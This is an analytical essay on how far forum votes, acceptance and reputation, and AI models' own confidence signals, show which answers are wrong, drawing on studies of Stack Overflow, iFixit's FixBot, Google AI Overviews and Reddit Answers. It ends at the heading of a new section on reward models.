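Moderators seem to notice generic text most. In *Possible AI answer bot?*, a discussion on iFixit's forum for topics about the site itself, they reviewed a member's suspected AI answers. A moderator called one answer, about a car's fuel pump, unusable. It did not consider whether the owner could reach the pump through a panel or would have to remove the fuel tank. He considered two others usable but not tailored to the question.

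The same moderator then tried ChatGPT on a question from someone whose printer would not turn on, even with a new power supply. ChatGPT suggested checking the power button, an internal fuse, the cable and the main board. When he gave it the printer's model, it produced seven suggestions, including a firmware update, even though the printer would not turn on.

His own answer began with one measurement, checking the voltages from the power supply with a cheap meter. If they were right, the fault was probably in the main board or the control panel. ChatGPT gave a similar order only after he pasted in his answer and asked it to explain the reasoning. This example involves only one printer and one critic of AI answers, but Rahman and colleagues also found long lists without a clear first step in GPT-5.4's advice on computers.

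iFixit has temporarily banned members who paste in AI answers in bulk. Some moderators also want members to say when they have used AI, which would tell readers to be more careful. The rule still depends on volunteers recognising the text, and a specific, confident answer with one wrong step would be harder to catch than a generic one.

### FixBot

In December 2025 iFixit launched FixBot, a chatbot that asks about the device and symptoms before suggesting a repair. It searches the company's 125,000 repair guides, its forum and a large collection of manuals, then directs the user to a suitable guide.

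iFixit has advertised FixBot as "trained on millions of successful iFixit community repairs". This is misleading if it suggests that the company built its own language model. In *Feedback*, a reply to a critic on its forum, iFixit explains that FixBot is not a new model and that the company pays other providers for the models it uses. FixBot's advantage is supposed to come from looking things up in the library and linking to what it finds, which also lets a user check the original guide.

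At launch, iFixit claimed that FixBot was "much better than other systems at not making stuff up". The company tests it on thousands of real repair questions, but the announcement gives no error rate and no scores for the other systems. iFixit admitted that FixBot sometimes gets things wrong and will be less reliable for devices without an iFixit guide.

Independent tests have been small. In *I couldn't fix it with iFixit's AI FixBot*, a 2025 article for The Verge, Hollister tried FixBot on a games console, a heat pump and an old Sony cathode-ray tube monitor. Such a monitor can hold a lethal charge even after it is unplugged. FixBot warned about the danger, but told him to discharge the anode, the tube's high-voltage connection, before opening the case, even though the anode is inside the case. It also told him to slide a tool under the anode's rubber cap. An expert on these monitors said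 this was a bad idea for an amateur, partly because the caps on this type of monitor are glued down and break easily.

iFixit then added the monitor's service manual to the library. In a second conversation, FixBot gave the safer advice to leave the monitor unplugged for a long time first. But the actual fault was a broken power cord, and FixBot did not ask about the cord until Hollister brought it up. It wanted him to take out a circuit board and melt the solder again, and it chose a board that did not contain the power circuitry. When he sent a photo, it saw signs of a cracked joint that the expert said was fine.

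Wiens said FixBot had probably followed the manual, which the manufacturer wrote for technicians who would already have ruled out a bad cord. This seems likely, and it would limit what a larger library can achieve, because an accurate manual can still start in the wrong place for a beginner. Wiens said iFixit's own troubleshooting guides start with the power cable, so FixBot should do better where it has one.

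FixBot sometimes made mistakes even with a good guide. The first step in iFixit's written instructions for opening the games console, a Nintendo 64, is to remove its front feet. FixBot's spoken version left that out, and the feet fell to the floor. When the lid would not close again, FixBot needed several attempts to find the reason, which Google's Gemini had given on the first try. For the heat pump, FixBot's first list of suggestions included cleaning the filters, which seemed to solve the problem, but other chatbots suggested that too. When Hollister continued without mentioning that he had cleaned the filters, FixBot never asked about them and eventually told him to call a technician.

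Another reviewer reported a better experience in *I repaired my car and home appliance with iFixIt's new AI app*. Wiens told Hollister that FixBot had helped with 15,000 successful repairs during testing, but we can't calculate a success rate without the number of failed repairs. He also agreed that iFixit should do better on dangerous devices such as these monitors and microwave ovens. After speaking to Hollister, iFixit labelled the voice mode an early version, and its *FixBot Pro* page still called it experimental in July 2026.

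## What votes, acceptance and reputation reveal about wrong answers

Chen and colleagues found that score, acceptance and reputation were of little help in identifying insecure Java code. But such code seems to work, and votes and acceptance might be much more useful for identifying answers that fail as soon as somebody tries them.

### What voters respond to

*The Myopia of Crowds* examined 23 million votes on 250 Stack Exchange communities. Burghardt and colleagues reconstructed each page as it was just before somebody voted for an answer or accepted one, and worked out which features of the answers best predicted the choice. They had no independent measure of which answers were good.

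They described every answer by 12 features, such as its position on the page, its age, its author's reputation and its share of all the words written in reply to the question ("word share"), which roughly measures how much of the screen it fills. They scaled most of the features from 0 to 1, then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns the features into a probability that a user will choose the answer. The fitting shrinks the weight of any feature that adds little to the prediction, so a large weight means the feature helps a lot.

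Position and word share had the largest weights. Reputation, readability and the number of links mattered little. An answer's total word count had a slightly negative weight, so voters apparently preferred answers that were long compared with competing answers, rather than long answers as such.

The accepted mark also attracted votes. Voters already tended to favour the answer that the asker would later accept, which suggests that the two groups partly agree about quality. Once the mark appeared, voters usually favoured that answer even more, although its text had presumably changed little.

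All three tendencies grew stronger as the number of answers rose from two towards 20. People may read less carefully when there are more answers, or those who vote late, when a page has filled up, may be less careful to begin with. Burghardt and colleagues could not tell which. The order in which answers appeared had little effect, which is evidence against a third explanation, that later answers improve on earlier ones and deserve the votes.

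Votes may therefore be least reliable on popular questions with many answers. But about half of all questions get one answer or none, so voters have no answers to compare. If a question's only answer has a score of 12, we know that people liked it but not whether they would have preferred another.

The main weakness of this study is that its regression can't fully distinguish voters who read only the first answer from voters who carefully read all ten. Good answers tend to rise to the top, so careful readers would often choose the first one too.

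A follow-up study, *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2019), addressed this problem using a change Stack Exchange made in August 2009. The site stopped listing answers with equal scores from oldest to newest and began listing them in random order. Coming first made the older of two tied answers up to 30% more likely to get the next vote. On Stack Overflow pages with 15 answers, for example, its chance was about 45% when it always came first and 35% when the order was random. The change in order had nothing to do with quality, so this is much better evidence that position itself attracts votes.

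The researchers also paid about 500 people to choose the most correct answer to questions about English. The answers appeared in random order, sometimes with invented scores beside them. When people saw eight answers with scores, they chose one of the top four 68% of the time. The scores had no measurable effect once the researchers accounted for position, so they seemed to work by making people favor the top answers more. Participants earned 50 cents for ten questions, so they had more reason to hurry than someone trying to fix a broken program.

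However, in *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness*, Figl, Kirchner and colleagues (2025) had 91 people rate answers on an imitation of Stack Overflow and found that neither position nor score significantly affected the ratings. The results may be compatible, because someone asked to rate an answer will probably read it, whereas a voter may never scroll down to it.

Quality also matters to some extent. When Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman averaged out the effect of position, different groups of participants tended to favour the same answers, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.80. Participants were evidently responding to something in the text, though it could have been clarity as much as correctness.

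### A hundred copied votes against ten independent ones

Early votes raise an answer's position, and a higher position attracts more votes, so later votes partly repeat earlier ones. This can make 100 votes less informative than ten independent ones. Suppose a question has two answers, only one of them right, and a person who reads both picks the right one 70% of the time. In one case, the first voter reads both answers and 99 others copy that vote. In another, ten people read both answers and vote without seeing each other's choices.

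| Votes | Majority is right if each reader is right 70% of the time | Majority is right if each reader is right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 100, all copying the first | 70% | 30% |
| 10, independent (a coin settles ties) | 90% | 10% |
| 100, independent | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

A hundred votes copied from one another are no more informative than a single vote, but they give an answer a score ten times as high as ten independent votes would, which makes it look more convincing.

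Voters don't all copy one another, but even a weak tendency to do so makes their votes less informative. If any two votes have a correlation of *r*, then *n* votes carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 votes are worth about nine independent ones. The 0.1 is an illustration. Nobody has measured the correlation for Stack Overflow, and it surely varies from page to page, so a reader can't tell how many independent opinions a score of 100 represents.

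The last column of the table covers questions on which most readers pick the wrong answer. The Java code that accepts any certificate is probably an example. Independence makes the result worse on these questions, because a vote among ten independent voters picks the right answer only 10% of the time, and a vote among a hundred almost never does.

### The asker's choice against outside judges

*Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* found 66% agreement between askers and outside evaluators, only 16 percentage points above what guessing would have produced, because each question had just two answers. The evaluators were paid online workers with jobs related to information technology. Up to ten of them judged each question and rated their confidence, and the researchers added up these ratings to determine the winning answer.

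The asker and the evaluators would agree 66% of the time if they reliably agreed on about a third of the questions and chose at random on the rest. With the 184 questions that remained after quality checks, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so acceptance almost certainly predicts the evaluators' choice better than chance, but not by much.

The evaluators often disagreed (their agreement score was 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so no asker could have matched them all. The askers also had an advantage because they could run the code on their own machines. The accepted answer was probably the later of the two in most cases, because the researchers left out answers posted after it, and some askers may already have tried the earlier answer without success.

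Llama 3 8B, a small language model, agreed with the evaluators 76% of the time, more often than the askers did. But this figure covers only the 104 questions on which the model picked the same answer regardless of the order of the options, and those questions may have been easier.

Burghardt and colleagues also found that askers' choices were easier to predict than voters' from an answer's position and word share. They suggest that askers are less able than voters to recognise a correct answer. The correlation between an answer's score and its acceptance was only 0.1 to 0.2. The researchers therefore think a high score may be a better sign of quality than acceptance, but they didn't check either against correctness.

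### What people earn reputation for

An author's reputation shows, at best, how useful other people have found that author in the past. In *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users' expertise?* (2021), Wang, German and colleagues traced how 93,053 users with at least 1,000 points each had earned them. Most (78.5%) had earned the majority of their points from upvotes on answers, which is some evidence of expertise, but 13.8% had earned the majority from upvotes on questions.

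One user had 38,202 points, 89% of them from asking a single question that received 6,808 upvotes. Many programmers evidently had the same question, but asking it does not show that the user could have answered it.

Users' points were also spread unevenly across their answers. The median user had written 60 answers and got 12% of all their points from the most successful one and 29% from the top five. About 35% of a typical user's answers had earned no points, though some of those may have been good answers to questions that few people read. A reader who sees 5,000 points beside a name can't tell whether they came from many useful answers or from one that happened to be popular.

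Reputation is probably more informative at the top of the range. The share of points earned from answers rose with total reputation until about 40,000 points and then levelled off. Wang and colleagues propose a different measure, the largest number *v* for which a user has written *v* answers with at least *v* upvotes each. A single heavily upvoted answer would add only one to this number, but a user who often received undeserved upvotes would still score highly.

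A user's reputation points also carry over from one subject to another. *Contextual Documentation Referencing on Stack Overflow* (2019) examined questions that had attracted links to the official Android documentation. The people asking them had a median reputation of 1,063.5, compared with 86 for other askers. Many were experienced in another area, often programming for Apple's iOS. If one of these iOS programmers answered an Android question, the points beside their name would mostly reflect other users' votes on their iOS answers.

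It's unclear whether reputation also attracts votes that an answer doesn't deserve. *Gender Disparities* cites 2019 research in which users favoured posts by high-reputation authors regardless of quality, but *The Myopia of Crowds* found that reputation had little weight. Some users cheat by forming voting rings, which *Reputation Gaming in Crowd Technical Knowledge Sharing* (2025) describes as groups whose members repeatedly upvote one another's posts.

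### Answers that are out of date

An answer keeps its votes even if it becomes wrong. To find outdated answers, Zhang and colleagues searched Stack Overflow for comments containing "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date", and found 52,177 answers with such comments. In 58.4% of cases the comment came within 24 hours of the answer, so they concluded that over half of these answers were probably already out of date when posted.

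This figure does not apply to all outdated answers on the site. An answer that went out of date years after it was posted entered the sample only if somebody pointed it out, and people probably look at an answer most closely on its first day. In a manual check, a quarter of the flagged answers were not obsolete.

The 58.4% figure is partly good news for the forum, because it means readers caught many outdated answers almost at once. In one case, someone pointed out an obsolete function within two minutes, and the author corrected the answer.

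Such corrections were uncommon. Of the 669 answers that the researchers confirmed as obsolete, one in five was updated, after an average of 119 days. In 6.3% of cases, somebody posted a newer answer instead. In the whole collection, Zhang and colleagues found no asker who had moved the accepted mark to another answer after a comment flagged the first as obsolete, even though 44% of the flagged answers were accepted. An accepted mark therefore shows what worked for one person at one time, and readers shouldn't expect anyone to have reconsidered it.

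Leaving an old answer alone is sometimes reasonable. About 64% of the confirmed cases still worked for people with older software, who might need them. But users also neglected answers that were useful to almost nobody. They updated only 5.7% of the 10,793 answers that mentioned internet standards that had since been replaced.

### Corrections in comments and edits

The best evidence in the forum's favour comes from comments. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Reading Answers on Stack Overflow*, labelled 3,000 of the 32.3 million comments users had left under answers by August 2017. Of these, 17.3% pointed out a weakness, such as a bug or a limitation, and another 5.1% supplied a correction. If the sample is typical, readers had posted more than five million criticisms of answers.

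More than half of the comments arrived within a day of the answer. On accepted answers, 77% of comments came after the acceptance. One accepted answer from 2010 had a score of 376, but a 2013 comment explaining that it was not completely correct reached a score of 1,135. Someone who looked only at the answer's score and accepted mark would have trusted it and missed the correction just below it.

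Comments are easy to miss, however, because the site shows only five under each answer by default. Users can upvote a comment but not downvote it, and writing one earns no reputation, as *RAG-Reflect* (2026) explains. In *A Study of Update Request Comments in Stack Overflow Answer Posts*, Sheikhaei, Tian and Wang (2023) examined 1,221 comments and found that around half reported a problem or asked for more detail. Votes did not distinguish these comments from the rest.

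Within 24 hours, 55.3% of these requests were resolved, but 36.5% were still open after a year. Only about 8% were resolved in between, so a request still open after a day had about an 82% chance of staying open for a year. The likely reason is that authors stop paying attention after the first day.

*Reading Answers on Stack Overflow* reports a worse figure: users edited at most 14.1% of commented answers after any comment. Many of those comments only said thanks, so no edit was needed. The researchers also seem to have compared each answer's last edit with its latest comment. If so, they would have missed any bug fix that the answer's author followed with a comment such as "fixed, thanks".

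Comments on Stack Overflow can lead to corrections within minutes. *SOTorrent* (2018), a dataset of every version of every Stack Overflow post, contains an answer that its author edited three times in 35 minutes as the asker reported back. In a sample of 50 posts with a comment and an edit within ten minutes of each other, the two were clearly related in 34. The sample was deliberately drawn from posts where a connection was likely, so it doesn't show how common such quick corrections are.

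The site's rules also make wrong answers harder to correct. Its guidelines discourage suggesting corrections in comments and recommend editing the answer instead. But a user with fewer than 2,000 points needs approval for an edit, and Zhang and colleagues show a case in which reviewers rejected one, saying it should have been a comment.

Many useful corrections had apparently not been made because nobody had the time. Mai, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Answers*, trained a language model to rewrite code in response to comments. They submitted its edits for 50 comments that nobody had acted on, and Stack Overflow accepted 21. The other 29 edits may have been bad or unnecessary, but at least 21 answers had a known, fixable problem.

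These studies provide little evidence on how well downvotes identify wrong answers, though they should be the most direct warning. The incentives are weak. Under the rules Wang and colleagues list, an upvote earns the answerer ten points, while a downvote takes away only two and also takes one from the downvoter. An answer that collected 300 upvotes while it still worked would need 300 downvotes to return to a score of zero.

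A competing answer can expose an error by contradicting it, but not if both answers make the same mistake, as all 22 answers to the byte-count question did.

### Errors that readers can test and errors that stay hidden

Votes should be most useful for catching errors that show up at once and affect most people who try the answer. If the code contains a syntax error or calls a function that doesn't exist, the asker finds out within minutes, doesn't accept the answer and may report the error message. Zhang and colleagues found that askers were more likely than other users to support their complaints with errors they got when running the code. Acceptance is also better evidence that an answer is free of these errors, because the asker has probably run the code. But that's one test on one computer, and some people presumably vote without trying the answer.

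Rare errors are harder to detect from votes. Mai and colleagues describe an answer from August 2014 with code for listing the topics in a messaging service. The code worked for anyone with up to 100 topics but ran forever for anyone with more. Nobody reported this until July 2015, after thousands of visits to the page. Most visitors who tried the code would have found that it did what they wanted, so their upvotes would have honestly reflected their experience.

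Suppose a piece of code fails once in every 1,000 uses, and 1,000 people each try it once before voting. The chance that at least one of them sees it fail is 63%. If exactly one person does and votes it down while the others vote it up, the score is 998, which looks the same as a perfect record. If that person writes a comment instead, everyone who reads it can learn about the bug. Because a score combines everyone's experiences, it hides rare failures that a single comment can describe. Readers who need code to work in unusual conditions should pay much more attention to the comments than to the score.

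Insecure code may never even draw a comment pointing out the flaw, because an attacker has no reason to report it and the programmer may not connect a later theft with an answer copied years earlier. More votes from people who only checked that the program runs would not help. Finding the flaw takes someone who knows what to look for, or a tool such as CodeQL. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that the typical insecure answer scored about as well as the typical secure one.

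Upvotes can also fail to expose bad repair and medical advice. Someone whose phone turns on after a battery replacement may upvote the instructions that evening, months before the damaged battery starts to swell. Many minor illnesses get better whatever the patient does, so patients may sincerely thank someone for useless advice. Upvotes from people who followed the advice are better evidence that a loose connector was the problem than that a medical treatment worked.

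Researchers don't appear to have tested directly whether voters penalize obvious faults more than hidden ones. They could collect answers with known faults, sort them by how soon a user would notice the fault, and compare each answer's score with that of a correct answer on the same page. If voters do, the faulty answers would score well below the correct ones when the code fails at once, but not when it fails only under attack or with unusual data.

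## What a model's answer reveals about its own errors

A chatbot's answer lacks the comments that help forum readers most, but a model can produce some warnings about its errors. Researchers have tested three: the probabilities of the words in an answer, agreement among repeated answers to the same question, and confidence stated in words. All three give some indication of which answers are wrong, but they work worst on mistakes the model makes every time. Most readers never see these warnings.

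### Three measures of confidence

A model writes an answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece and picks one, usually a likely one. Suppose someone asks which version of a library introduced a function, and the model gives "3" a probability of 40% and "4" a probability of 35%. The answer may state "version 3" without showing that "version 4" was nearly as likely.

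Software can combine these probabilities into a score for the whole answer. A low score suggests an error, but a correct answer sometimes scores low too, because it can be worded in many ways and each wording is then fairly unlikely. Users also need access to the probabilities, and *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies often withhold them for their commercial models.

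Any user can ask a model the same question in several new chats and compare the answers. Within a single chat, the model can see its earlier answer and may repeat it. If three new chats answer "version 2", "version 3" and "version 4", at least two of them are wrong.

Asking the model for a percentage is easier still, but the percentage may be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models that stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Word probabilities separated their right answers from their wrong ones substantially better. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal calculations of the models tested contained a well-calibrated estimate of their accuracy, but this estimate was almost unrelated to the confidence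 they stated. A model's internal calculations may therefore contain better information about its errors than the percentage the user sees.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared all three kinds of signal on 50 graduate-level science questions, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Agreement tracked correctness slightly better than the other two, but with so few questions the differences could easily be due to chance. None of the three was reliable enough to use alone for choosing which answers to trust.

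### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers given at 80% confidence, a well-calibrated model gets about 80 right, so a model that gets only 60 right is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

If the model had stated 60% confidence in each of its 100 answers, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but the reader still couldn't have told the 60 right answers from the 40 wrong ones. To be useful, the stated confidence also has to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

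The Brier score takes both into account. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The model that gave 80% every time scores (60 × 0.2² + 40 × 0.8²) / 100 = 0.28. Giving 60% every time would only improve this to 0.24. A model that gave 95% for its right answers and 20% for its wrong ones would score about 0.02.

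ffrench-Constant and colleagues used this score to test 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 on 200 multiple-choice questions. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, despite reasonable accuracy in several cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, though one person is a weak basis for comparing models with people.

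Fifty of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The models mostly stated 25% confidence on these, so they can report that they are guessing when asked for a number. Most of the overconfidence of the worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, came from questions about physical situations and the exact wording of books, where a wrong answer can look as plausible as a right one.

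Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models on 41 questions about invented financial documents, asking each question three times. The models received either only the relevant files or a whole folder in which they had to find them. The table covers answers given with at least 90% confidence:

| Model and files | Answers | Average stated confidence | Marked right |
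|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, relevant files | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, whole folder | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5, relevant files | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, whole folder | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

GPT-5.6-sol's confidence was in this range for every answer when it had only the relevant files, so its confidence could not be used to identify the 17% that were wrong. Fable 5 was close to calibrated and reported lower confidence more often. In the whole-folder test, only one of its six answers with confidence below 60% was right.

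The true gaps are probably somewhat smaller than those in the table, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers for their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". In the whole-folder test, the six tested models gave at least 80% confidence for 72% of their wrong answers under the original grading, and for about 50% under a provisional regrading. No model declined to answer, though the test did not score declining as an outcome.

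Chatbot users don't normally get a confidence percentage unless they ask for one, and none of these studies tested whether readers would act on it. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study often missed ChatGPT's errors. They might have checked an answer more carefully if it had come with a confidence of 40%, and less carefully if every answer had come with 98%.

### Errors that a model repeats

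Asking a model the same question several times can expose an error only if its answers differ. Suppose a model gets one question wrong on 30% of tries and another question wrong in the same way on every try. Five tries at the first question will include both right and wrong answers about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵ − 0.3⁵), so the user has a good chance of noticing a problem. Repeating the second question will not reveal the error, however many times the user asks.

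A model that learned the byte-count bug from Stack Overflow could easily repeat it in every new chat. Asking again many times averages out the randomness in its word choice but doesn't correct what it has learned.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well different methods catch such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They asked open-weight models from 2024 each question 15 extra times and separated the wrong answers that never changed in meaning from those that did. They scored each method by how often it rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

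| Method | Errors that varied | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Word probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |

Agreement fails almost by definition, since the researchers had selected errors on which all the answers agreed. The drop for word probabilities is more informative because it suggests that the model also assigns high probabilities to the words of a mistake it makes every time, so a user who can see them would often get no warning either.

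Larger models made far fewer errors that varied when they answered the same question repeatedly, but about as many that stayed the same. If this holds for current models, repeating a question will catch a shrinking share of their mistakes.

Ding also found that GPT-4.1 often repeats the same wrong answer. Ding collected 50 answers to each graduate-level science question. For 77% of the questions, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but about as accurate, so GPT-4.1's greater consistency was not a sign of greater accuracy. In a small check of newer models, high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

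These error rates do not apply directly to forum questions. The science questions were very hard, and the answer key may have been wrong for a few of them. They also had four options, and some of the agreement came from a tendency to favour certain positions in the list. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer stayed the same for only 35% of the questions. Agreement was a somewhat better guide to correctness on competition mathematics, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. Most forum questions are also open-ended, so agreement may be a better guide there than the 48% suggests.

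### Asking several models

Ten people who answer a question on a forum have learned from different books, jobs and mistakes, while ten answers from one model come from the same training and differ only through chance in the choice of words. Different models also overlap in their errors, which limits their value as second opinions.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families answer questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. On one set of questions, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Adjusted for that correlation, the nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. On two other sets, they were equivalent to 2.4 and 2.5. Kohli estimated that ten human judgements were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

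This comparison favours people, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so a mistake shared by most of them would count as correct. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) avoided this problem by asking people and models whether news headlines were genuine or altered, a question whose answer the researchers knew. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means maximum overlap, people scored 0.387 and models 0.855. The models were more accurate individually, and groups that mixed people and models did better than either alone.

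Even a modest correlation can spoil a check by a second model. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *r* is the correlation between their errors. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, both would accept the same false claim only 0.5% of the time if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.3, both would accept about 2.5% of false claims, half the share that the better model accepts on its own.

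Pairing models from different developers did little to reduce the share of false claims that both models accepted. Gorbett and colleagues mostly read each model's verdicts from its internal calculations. With one method, pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% against 9.8%). With another method, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families.

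Tan and colleagues were more optimistic. They found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen's error was always the same. But Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time. These findings are compatible because Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model got right, while Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong. A second model will often expose an error by disagreeing, but if it is also wrong, there is a good chance that it will confirm the first model's mistake.

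Voting among many models does not solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote among them was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more when they were wrong, so better models may not make voting more useful.

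Agreement among models is still some evidence that their answer is right, though it is a weak reason to stop checking. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with 37% when at least one disagreed. Someone with a programming or repair question therefore has good reason to look further when models disagree.

### Checking answers to unanswered questions

Nie and colleagues searched Stack Exchange for unanswered questions to build UQ, which tests whether models can find errors when no reference answer exists. After applying their first filters, they used models to select the questions that were clear and difficult and had an objective answer. This left 7,685, from which people chose 500. Most of the 500 are about science and mathematics, but some ask, for example, for the title of a half-remembered science fiction book.

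Several models answered the questions, and a screening system built on OpenAI's o3 selected answers for expert review. It first inferred the question from the answer alone and compared the inferred question with the real one, which should catch misunderstandings of what the person wanted. It then checked for factual and logical errors, and finally assessed whether the whole answer was correct and complete. It ran each check three times and rejected any answer that failed even once.

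The screening models passed 15% of the answers from o3-pro, the best model, and none from GPT-4o. In total, 144 of the 500 questions had at least one answer that passed. By September 2025, people had checked 91 of these questions and found correct answers to 10. The share among all 144 may be higher, because wrong answers are easier to confirm than right ones and so were more likely to have been checked. A common fault was citing a reference that did not exist. The screening models missed these, probably because they did not search the web. A forum reader could have found the error by trying to look up the reference.

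Nie and colleagues argue that models are better at checking answers than at producing them. On 500 hard exam questions with known answers, o3 answered 20% correctly but gave the right verdict on 65% of other models' answers. These percentages are not really comparable, because a checker only has to choose between two verdicts and can score well by rejecting everything if most answers are wrong.

Their more detailed test of checking methods shows how much this matters. The published figures imply that only about 65 of its 500 answers (13%) were right, so rejecting every answer would have scored 87%, higher than the best checking method's 85.4%.

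That method was still useful as a filter. It passed about 40 answers, and 16 of them were correct, so an expert who read only those would have found a correct answer 40% of the time instead of 13%. But it also rejected about three-quarters of the correct answers. Simpler checks passed far too many wrong answers, particularly when the answers came from the checker's own model or a related one. The evidence therefore supports using models to decide what people should read first, but it does not establish that checking is easier for models than answering.

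The public ranking has hardly changed since. In June 2026, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* page listed nine models, none of them from 2026, and still credited them with ten solved questions. GPT-5 had the highest pass rate, at 17.6%, but no confirmed solutions. Since people have checked only some of the answers, the lack of confirmed solutions may reflect a shortage of volunteers more than GPT-5's ability. The ranking doesn't show how well current models would do, and they would probably solve many more of the questions.

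### Glue on pizza

A model can also repeat a forum's mistake without the context that would have warned a reader. Google's AI Overviews are summaries by a language model that appear with search results. In May 2024, shortly after Google released them to everyone in the United States, a search for "cheese not sticking to pizza" returned advice to use glue. Digital Trends reported that the source was an 11-year-old Reddit comment that was clearly a joke.

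Google publicly explained this and other errors in *AI Overviews*, where it blamed "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums" without naming Reddit. It also discussed an answer about how many rocks a person should eat, which came from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Google added that many of the screenshots circulating at the time were fake, including some that showed dangerous advice about smoking during pregnancy.

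Google had designed AI Overviews to show only information backed up by top web results. That should reduce invented facts, but it did not protect against the glue advice, which was on the web. Asking again might not have helped, because the search could have found the same comment each time. The reader's best safeguard was the links in AI Overviews, since anyone who opened the original thread could have seen the joke in context.

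Google said it had made more than a dozen changes, including limiting satire and humour, reducing the use of posts by ordinary users where they could lead to misleading advice, and tightening the rules on when an overview appears, especially for health. In June, Fortune (2024) reported that the glue result still sometimes came up. It also cited research by the marketing company BrightEdge in which the share of searches with an overview had fallen from 84% to 15%, but Google disputed those numbers.

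There is no good public figure for how often such errors occurred. Google reported content policy violations on fewer than one in seven million unique queries with an AI Overview, but that figure counts harmful or obscene content and may not include bad cooking advice. Google also said the overviews were about as accurate as its older featured snippets, but didn't give the accuracy of either.

### Reddit Answers on pain relief

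Bad medical advice is harder to recognise than advice to put glue on pizza. Reddit Answers is Reddit's chatbot, which summarises users' posts. In October 2025, a moderator was reading r/FamilyMedicine in the Reddit app when the app offered a related answer from the chatbot, titled "Approaches to pain management without opioids". According to 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin*, the answer suggested kratom, a plant extract that US regulators warn can cause liver damage, seizures and addiction. Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin* adds that the answer told people with chronic pain to stop their current prescriptions and take high doses of kratom.

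The heroin answer that made headlines came after the moderator asked whether there was a medical rationale for using heroin against pain, according to Futurism's *Reddit’s AI Suggests That People Suffering Chronic Pain Try Opioids*. The chatbot replied that heroin and other strong narcotics "are sometimes used in pain management", subject to strict regulations. It quoted a user who said heroin had saved their life, and mentioned that the user had become addicted. The kratom advice was arguably worse, because nobody had asked about kratom and the advice appeared under a title that promised a safer alternative to opioids.

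The heroin story was one person's experience on the forum, where other users could vote on it or reply, but the chatbot's answer presented it as evidence on a general medical question. This may have been more misleading because the answer appeared on r/FamilyMedicine, a forum about medical practice, where some readers would presumably expect a doctor to have approved the advice.

After 404 Media asked about the answers, Reddit stopped showing related answers on sensitive topics beside users' posts. Its statement was about where these answers appear, so the chatbot may still give the same answers to someone who asks it directly. Reddit also said that the chatbot excludes private, quarantined and adult communities and some mature topics, but those exclusions would not keep out bad advice from an ordinary health forum.

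Moderators had asked for a way to turn the feature off in their own communities or to flag a dangerous answer, but Engadget found no sign that Reddit planned to offer either option. Moderators could remove a user's post recommending kratom, but not the chatbot's answer recommending it on the same page.

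## Training a reward model on forum votes

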